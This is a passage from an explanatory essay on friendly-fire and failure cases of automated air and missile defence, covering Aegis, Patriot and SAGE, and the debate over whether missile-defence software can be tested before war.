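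The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft in June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. The A-6 was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun to fire at. The gun either locked on to the aircraft from the start or moved from the target up the tow cable to the aircraft. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the officer in charge had given the order to fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's engagement zone.

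The Yugiri's officer intended to fire at the towed target, but his order could not specify whether the gun should engage the target or the aircraft towing it. Both were moving in the same direction at the same speed, so both could pass the motion test, and the aircraft was probably the stronger radar reflector. If he had waited a little longer, the gun could not have selected the aircraft. A better motion test would not have helped, because a towed target has to move like an attacker.

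### Correct data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civil and military aircraft used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and warned it several times by radio but got no answer. The captain then gave the order to fire, so a doctrine statement did not launch the missiles automatically.

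Aegis had recorded its own data, so the Navy's investigators could compare the measurements with what the crew remembered and reported:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code as well |
| Course | Along a commercial air route | An attack on the ship |

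Accounts differ on how the confusion began. Scharre writes that an F-14 took off at nearly the same time and that the crew mixed up the two tracks. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his IFF cursor over the airport, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The error about height was easier to make because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to read its height from a small display and compare successive readings.

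Work attributes the shootdown to cognitive overload and thinks better automation for combining the data might have prevented it. Scharre argues that well-written doctrine should not have made the computer fire. The invented rule above supports him, since the airliner would have failed its height condition by more than 9,000 feet. But under a rule to attack any nearby track labelled hostile, the computer would have fired, because the crew had mistakenly given the airliner that label. Automation would have helped only if the rule depended on measurements such as height.

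### A friendly aircraft without an identity

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had the opposite problem on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the information in its system was wrong. The cruiser was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking ships. That night the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with missiles and drones. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy's finding that the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones.

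As American F/A-18 fighters came back to land, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two of them. One crew watched a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

The fighters appeared on the Gettysburg's displays as "unknown", and her crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Several things that should have shown otherwise had failed or were working badly:

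- The IFF system had intermittent faults, such as out-of-date replies and replies that did not match up with tracks.
- Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and was unreliable for weeks beforehand.
- The ship had reduced her own radar coverage to let a helicopter land.
- The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had a fault in its radar.

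The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over as the fighters returned. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

The crew's ignorance of the fault mattered as much as the fault itself. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten friendly aircraft approach for every missile, and missiles never send a friendly reply. If a working IFF system misses 1% of friendly replies, a track without a reply has a 1/(1 + 10 × 0.01), or 91%, chance of being a missile. If faults hide half of the replies, the chance falls to 1/(1 + 10 × 0.5), or 17%. A crew that assumed the system was working would treat a missing reply as strong evidence of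 a missile when it was very weak evidence.

The Navy expects equipment to fail in action. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to explain how to match weapons to threats "under casualty conditions", when parts of the system are not working. But this procedure cannot help a watch team that does not know a part has failed.

Automatic firing would not have prevented this error. Under a doctrine statement like the invented one, the ship could have fired at the returning fighters, perhaps including the third, which the crew spared. The Vincennes case therefore supports automation where the data are good and the crew is overloaded, but it is weak evidence for automation on a ship with faulty identification equipment.

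The Navy's investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. They found that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Someone on a fighter had called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting, but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

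The published explanations differ on how much the equipment contributed. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes. Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, so the Navy probably did not consider the crew the only problem.

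The incident also weakens Scharre's argument in *Army of None* that a disciplined organisation can operate a dangerous and complex system safely. He cited as evidence the nearly thirty years after the Vincennes without a similar incident. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Army's Patriot crews after their classification errors of 2003, told him that Aegis crews had the advantage of using their system at sea every day. But the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of fuel ships had cut a planned exercise with the group from ten days to two. The lack of similar incidents may also be partly because American warships rarely had to defend themselves against missiles before the Houthi campaign began in late 2023.

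### The case for automatic firing

The Navy's main argument is that crews sometimes cannot respond in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew did not fire in defence, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The Vincennes shootdown happened in the same waters 14 months later, and the Vincennes's captain had good reason to fear waiting too long.

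In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 600 knots, a missile covers a nautical mile in six seconds. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy shoots down its own fighter jet amid fresh airstrikes* reports that sailors in the Red Sea had "just seconds" to make decisions under Houthi fire.

The curve of the Earth limits how much warning even a perfect radar can give. A radar 50 feet above the water can first detect a missile flying at 16 feet when it is about 13.6 nautical miles away (1.23 × (√50 + √16)). A missile travelling at 600 knots covers that distance in 82 seconds, and one flying twice as fast covers it in 41.

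At the Aegis school, Scharre timed a simulated manual launch at well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. If a manual launch takes 40 seconds and an automatic launch takes 5, the 600-knot missile is about 7 miles away when the ship fires manually and nearly 13 miles away when it fires automatically. The extra distance leaves more time for another shot if the first one misses. Against the faster missile, a 40-second manual launch comes just before impact and is useless.

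Galluch thought a good crew could handle one or two missiles by hand, so speed alone did not justify automatic firing. He was more worried about a raid from several directions while the same ten or twelve people were also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats. "You can miss things coming in," he told Scharre. Crews therefore prepare separate packages of doctrine for ordinary conditions and for saturation, when there are more incoming threats than the crew can handle. Even with automatic firing, the ship has a limited number of missiles and of radars to guide them.

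### Controls on the rules and the weapons

A ship's doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis, starts drafting the statements months before a deployment. Its members consider the expected missions, the region and the likely threats, and examine how the rules overlap. The captain approves the result, and only he may activate weapons doctrine unless he has delegated that power in writing to the officer on watch who directs the fighting. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready.

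When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew test the rules against real traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. They can do this safely because the Fire Inhibit Switch stops voltage from reaching the weapons, whatever the computer orders, when its key is removed or turned to red. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live.

This test is a good way to find an airliner or a fishing fleet that meets a badly written condition. It is less likely to expose the problem with the fighter in the invented rule, because friendly aircraft with working IFF would not trigger that rule. To expose it, the crew would have to have some aircraft fly past with their IFF switched off, or simulate an IFF failure.

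In the demonstration that Scharre watched, the officer kept the key at red even after the crew activated Auto-Special. He turned it to green for the shot and back to red as soon as the missile launched. In another run, the crew pressed a button to destroy their own missile in flight. The crew showed impressive control, but over a single launch that everyone in the room expected. During a saturation raid, the officer would probably have to leave the key at green. The key would then protect a friendly aircraft only if someone noticed the mistake in time to turn it back. The War Zone reports that on the Gettysburg, where a person had ordered each launch, calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

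Scharre rejects Aegis as a precedent for weapons that hunt for targets without supervision. In the U.S. Army's *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, he compares such a weapon to an Aegis ship whose crew set it to Auto-Special, pointed it towards enemy territory and abandoned it. The ship would have the same computer and rules, but nobody aboard to correct a mistaken identification or turn the key.

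## Target classification in the Patriot system

The crew of a Patriot battery, part of the US Army's mobile air and missile defence, rely more on firing conditions written by programmers than the crew of an Aegis ship do, who write many of their own. Patriot's software assigns each track to a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and the class largely determines whether the battery may fire. If the software misclassifies a track, a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

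### From track to class

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a battery as a radar, a control station, eight launchers and a communications unit. About six batteries make up a battalion, whose command centre coordinates them. The radar records an object's successive positions, from which the computer calculates its height, speed and direction. The computer then compares the track with stored information on each type of target. Operators set in advance which types the system should intercept.

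The battery can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of a British inquiry, lists the lack of a reply among the characteristics that Patriot uses to identify hostile missiles. An aircraft with a broken transponder is therefore more likely to be classified as a hostile missile.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the classes had very different consequences:

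| Class | Typical evidence | What a battery could do |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Slower flight, perhaps an IFF reply | Hold fire, because Patriot had no air-defence role |
| Anti-radiation missile | Flight towards the battery, no IFF reply | Fire in self-defence |
| Ballistic missile | Very high speed, on a path to a predicted impact point | Fire to protect troops and bases |

Like the Harpy drone, an anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's transmissions, so a crew that detects one approaching has good reason to think their battery is the target.

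In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Automatic mode is therefore supervised in the sense used here. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little more from people than permission to start, and its owners would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence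 an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised against using that mode.

### The clock at Dhahran

The Army began to use automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to work through each step. On 25 February, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the strike also wounded 97 people, and no Patriots fired.

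The failure occurred while the computer was confirming the target's class. When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would appear next and examines only the range gate, a small region around that point. The system confirms an object inside the gate as a Scud and filters out anything outside it.

To make the prediction, the computer needed the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was about 0.34 seconds.

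GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate (the number of counts follows from the hours):

| Continuous running | Counts | Error in time | Shift of range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The last column implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's approximate speed as 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres.

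Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery protecting the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about 250%. The radar was searching the wrong area, and the battery never engaged the incoming Scud.

GAO did not explain why the clock error failed to cancel out. The prediction depends on the time since the last detection, and if both clock readings had the same error, subtracting one from the other would remove nearly all of it. Over one second, the remaining error would move the gate by about 2 millimetres. The gate moved hundreds of metres, so the program must have combined a time that contained the accumulated error with one that did not, presumably because different parts of the software converted the count differently.

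Patriot's designers had expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and faced targets more than twice as fast. The shift grows in proportion to both target speed and running time, so an error that hardly mattered in the original role became disabling in the Gulf.

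The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack:

- 11 February: the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours.
- 16 February: the office released modified software that compensated for the error.
- 21 February: it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without stating how long that was.
- 25 February: the Scud hit the barracks.
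- 26 February: the modified software reached Dhahran.

Army officials said the delivery took ten days because transport was difficult to arrange in wartime. But the crew at Dhahran could have managed without the new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the gate shifted 20% in eight hours, it would shift 50% in 20 hours, and crews who were sent that figure would have known how often to restart. Officials did not work it out because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. More data might have corrected that assumption, but American commanders had declined to connect recorders to their own batteries because they feared causing a shutdown.

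The clock error was fail-safe in the sense that it stopped the system from firing. That is the right outcome for a faulty nuclear warhead, but here it left the soldiers in the barracks undefended.

Even a correct clock would not have guaranteed an interception. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army first claimed success against 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its figures to 79% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. It also reports that GAO later put the share of engaged Scuds destroyed at 9%, and the Israeli military at 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the dispute eight years after the war.

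### The British Tornado

Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

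At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A battery crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

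The Ministry of Defence summary calls the criteria "very broad" because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The IFF had passed a check before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there was no firm evidence that it had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 interrogations, and the inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

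All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. However, Mode 1 might not have saved this aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile.

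The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms.

The two governments emphasized different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how Patriot classified targets or how the Army operated it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident because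 some transponders will always fail, and the other factors determine whether those failures lead to deaths.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, according to Hawley. They apparently wanted someone to take a second look before the system could fire. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

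Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes three mistaken identifications. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, mistook the aircraft for a missile heading toward its position. The operators became "increasingly confident" because they all agreed that it was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

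In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false missile track on the display. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed on the F/A-18.

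*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a third version. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the accident, and he relied on unnamed sources for his account of it. They also told him that the order to ready the launchers had started an automatic launch. Operators could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

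These accounts differ on whether the computer misclassified the F/A-18 or displayed a missile that was not there, and on whether anyone intended to fire. The Army could not easily resolve either question because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

If Hawley and Riggs are right about the order, the standby setting meant to give people a chance to check again had become the trigger. The defect in BOMARC's test switch worked much the same way.

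The batteries' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of equipment and told one another what they had seen. Riggs describes a battery about 100 miles further south whose display changed the label of the other F/A-18 in the pair from "unknown" to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire.

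An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days, with some 60 Patriot batteries deployed. Patriot's two shootdowns of coalition aircraft amount to one per 20,500 flights. In *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, Hawley (2008) instead divides the two shootdowns by Patriot's 11 engagements, which gives a rate of 18%.

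The Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was two million, the system and its crews made a fatal error in only one observation in a million. Yet almost a fifth of the engagements were against friendly aircraft, because real targets were so rare. A pilot planning a flight needs to know the error rate per observation, while a crew about to fire needs to know the share of engagements that are against friendly aircraft. To reduce the expected number of fatal errors to one every ten wars of the same size, the system and its crews would have to lower their error rate to one in 20 million observations.

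The anti-radiation missile class had the worst record. All nine enemy targets that Patriot engaged in the war were ballistic missiles, so the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

A count of shootdowns also omits near misses. Riggs writes that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared. In Kuwait before the invasion, he watched soldiers prepare to fire at what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. He quotes an internal Army report, which found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war but that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, fewer than one in twenty of the missiles on the displays was real.

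### Hawley's account of over-trust

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. In his view, Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 war had made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and unsuccessfully urged system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode. The Army later used less experienced crews and trained them less.

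In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. An operator who mostly watches has little to do but many indications to monitor, and he loses the detailed understanding of the situation that he would need to intervene. He also gets less practice at controlling the system manually. Staying alert becomes harder as the system becomes more reliable. For example, if he sees 200 tracks a day and the system misclassifies one in 100,000, he will meet an error about once in 500 days and may finish his posting without seeing one.

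Crews therefore need better training as well as more of it. An Army board criticised the "rote drills" that crews practised before the war. A crew that has learned only to complete the steps quickly will do the same for a false track. Hawley wanted crews to practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the console.

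After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like the two shootdowns into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought that training was too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

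Hawley's long experience makes him a valuable witness, but he was also defending advice that the Army had ignored. His 1992 paper was not published until 2005. An Army specialist who read it after the accidents told him that it had predicted everything, but Hawley acknowledges that psychologists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

The evidence on false tracks supports Hawley's case for better training more strongly than his claim that crews trusted the machine naively. Soldiers who had watched non-existent missiles appear for weeks had good reason to doubt the display, and some did. One told Riggs that even during the first real engagement he had wondered whether the missile was genuine. On the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the same battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and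 was allowed to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the display and held fire. The crews' main difficulty may have been the lack of a quick way to tell false tracks from real ones. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

He would keep automatic firing because he thinks defending against a large ballistic missile raid would require it. In such a raid, operators who trust the system too little could stop it from intercepting the missiles.

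### Better identification and better links

The Defense Science Board gave more weight to the systems Patriot worked with. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Board recommended repairing Mode 4 and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

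The loss of the Tornado is good evidence for this argument. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft even with no change in the Patriot crew's training, and a link to headquarters might have shown the crew a friendly aircraft returning. Repairing a radio is also easier than keeping thousands of soldiers alert for months. The British recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

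The argument is weaker for the F/A-18. If the track was false, there was no aircraft at that position to answer an IFF query. The batteries were also in contact with one another, and according to Central Command, this made the error worse. A link helps if it provides different evidence, such as an air controller's record of where friendly aircraft are flying. Sharing only another Patriot battery's classification can spread a false track and make it look confirmed.

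The Board asked for more operator control as well as better equipment, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. It thought that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Army Research Laboratory had reached similar conclusions, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* summarises as a need for effective operator control and more expert crews.

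The Air Force responded to the second shootdown in 2003 by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so it hit no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq launched no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

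### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Official findings do not support blaming Patriot for the best-known recent cases. The investigation the Navy published in December 2025, which Air Force Times covered, concerned the Gettysburg and its Aegis system.

On 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming Patriot or any other weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, from unnamed sources, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

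An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report, an Army investigation found that radar and other defences did not detect the drone and that no alarm sounded. The drone therefore never became a track that a computer could classify, whereas at Dhahran the radar detected the Scud once and then searched for it in the wrong place.

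## Whether firing rules can be tested before a war

Patriot's clock error came to light only during a war. A national defence against nuclear bombers or missiles might never be tested that way, because its first battle would probably be its last. Engineers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can trust software that has to work the first time, against an enemy trying to make it fail.

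### SAGE and its exercises

Les Earnest, who described the BOMARC launch faults, argues in *Stories about SAGE* that the air-defence network would have worked only in peacetime. SAGE's computers needed an aircraft's distance and direction to track it. A bomber that jammed the radars would have hidden its distance and blurred its direction, and the tracking programs would then have failed. The computers were also above ground, because the Pentagon thought burying them, as MIT had advised, was too expensive. Many were on bomber bases, which the Soviet Union would have attacked anyway.

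Earnest blames the choice of sites on officers who wanted good clubs, but Frank Mertely, who helped plan the network from 1954, says the planners' first aim was to avoid major targets, and that the Air Force moved bombers to some of the bases a few years later. The Air Force eventually planned underground centres, but according to Volmar it suspended that programme in 1959, when digging had begun at only one site, in Ontario.

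Veterans also disagree about how well the defences did in exercises. Gary Odle, a weapons controller at the Duluth SAGE centre in the 1970s, recalls that his side "killed" about 99% of the attackers. He thought the result was a sham because the bombers always came in high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage. Joe Romito, who served with an Army missile brigade in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, replies that these exercises mainly tested the Army's Nike missiles. He remembers that the bombers jammed as hard as they could and the Nike units stopped a third of them at best.

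These are anecdotes told decades later without records, and both may be accurate, since they describe different weapons in different years. The gap between them matters a great deal when each bomber carries nuclear weapons. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each bomber, independently of the others, it stops all ten bombers in a raid about 90% of the time. If the chance is one in three, it stops all ten in about one raid in 59,000.

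An exercise tests a system only against the attack its planners choose, but flying real aircraft exposed errors that programmers had missed. A fighter pilot in early SAGE tests wove back and forth across his course because the program made no allowance for how widely an aircraft turns. He overshot some turns by six to eight miles, an error the programmers could correct after the flight.

### Safeguard

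Safeguard, the US missile defence of the 1970s, had to work much faster than SAGE. *Safeguard System*, a chapter of Bell Laboratories' history of the project, describes a single complex in North Dakota that protected Minuteman missiles. A long-range radar detected incoming warheads, and a second radar tracked them and guided two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan above the atmosphere and Sprint within it.

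Sprint had less time to work. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written for a later missile defence programme, explains that light decoys and heavy warheads separate as they enter the atmosphere. The defence can then tell them apart, but it has as little as 40 seconds to act.

Safeguard's computers searched for objects, tracked and classified them, managed the engagement and steered the interceptors. They sent the radar new commands every few milliseconds. At five-millisecond intervals, that would be 8,000 sets of commands in 40 seconds. Officers could monitor and direct the battle from consoles, but they could not have reviewed decisions at that rate.

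Engineers tested a prototype on the Pacific island of Meck from 1969 to 1974. They first tested the radar and missiles, then interceptions in a "light-threat environment", and finally the tracking and guidance rules that the North Dakota site would use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, adds that the testers fired only one or two missiles at the system at a time.

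Engineers simulated heavier attacks. Part of the computer generated artificial radar echoes while the rest ran the real defence program, which responded as it would in battle and sent its commands to simulated missiles. This could show whether the program kept up with many objects, but engineers had to write the attack onto a tape beforehand, so the simulated warheads and decoys behaved as American engineers expected Soviet ones to. The tests on Meck also could not include nuclear explosions, which a treaty had banned in the atmosphere since 1963, although Safeguard's own interceptors would have caused them.

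The test record is good evidence that a computer could detect a warhead and guide an interceptor to it, but much weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a large attack. Safeguard closed in 1976 after a few months of full operation and never faced such an attack.

### Parnas's argument

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied a defence in several layers. Weapons in orbit would attack missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes in which their engines burn. A hit at that stage could destroy about ten warheads. Other weapons would attack the surviving warheads in space and as they re-entered the atmosphere.

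The computer scientist David Parnas joined the programme's advisory panel on computing and resigned in June 1985. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could justifiably trust the software that SDI needed. His main steps were these:

1. A program that controls weapons has to contain assumptions about its targets, such as how to recognise them and how often to measure them. The United States did not know all the characteristics of Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change some of them on the day of battle.
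2. Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and radio links would survive an attack. Engineers had built software that coped with failures, but only where the failures were rare, independent and familiar, and where the computers had spare capacity and time.
3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Even a small change to an aircraft's software required tests on the ground and in the air, and errors still appeared in combat.
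4. Nobody could correct the program during the battle. The armed forces relied on such corrections. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks.
5. Without knowledge of the enemy, realistic tests or time for repairs, nobody would have good reason to believe that the software would work.

Parnas also explained why software needs so much testing. A slightly heavier load usually bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer a lot about those in between. But a program may handle one input correctly and fail completely on the next, and most programs have too many possible states to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that testing every sum of two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, at one sum a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. That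 figure fits if each number can be positive or negative, which gives (2 × 10⁸)² = 4 × 10¹⁶ sums.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a program correct instead of testing it. But the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and proving that a program matches its specification doesn't help if the specification describes the wrong kind of decoy. He expected no more from the artificial intelligence of the time. Its programmers copied the rules of thumb of human experts, and there were no experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

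Lin (1985) similarly warned in the *Scientific American* article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible to develop.

### Dividing the defence into groups

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, reported in December 1985. It agreed with him that the software would contain errors, that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, and that none of the contractors' designs it had seen dealt properly with either problem. But the panel blamed the designs, because the contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and had treated the software as something to add later.

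The panel wanted the weapons and sensors to work in local groups that depended little on one another. It estimated that close coordination of the whole defence, for instance to stop two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20% in some cases. Without that coordination, engineers could test one group and estimate how the others would perform. Planners already reasoned this way about offensive missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, they expected about 80% of the whole force to do the same, because one missile's failure did not normally cause another's.

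A calculation with invented figures shows the attraction of dividing a defence into separately controlled groups. Suppose a centrally controlled defence has a 10% chance of complete software failure, and another has ten groups, each with its own 10% chance. Both lose a tenth of their performance on average. But if the groups fail independently, the chance that nine or more fail together is only about one in 110 million.

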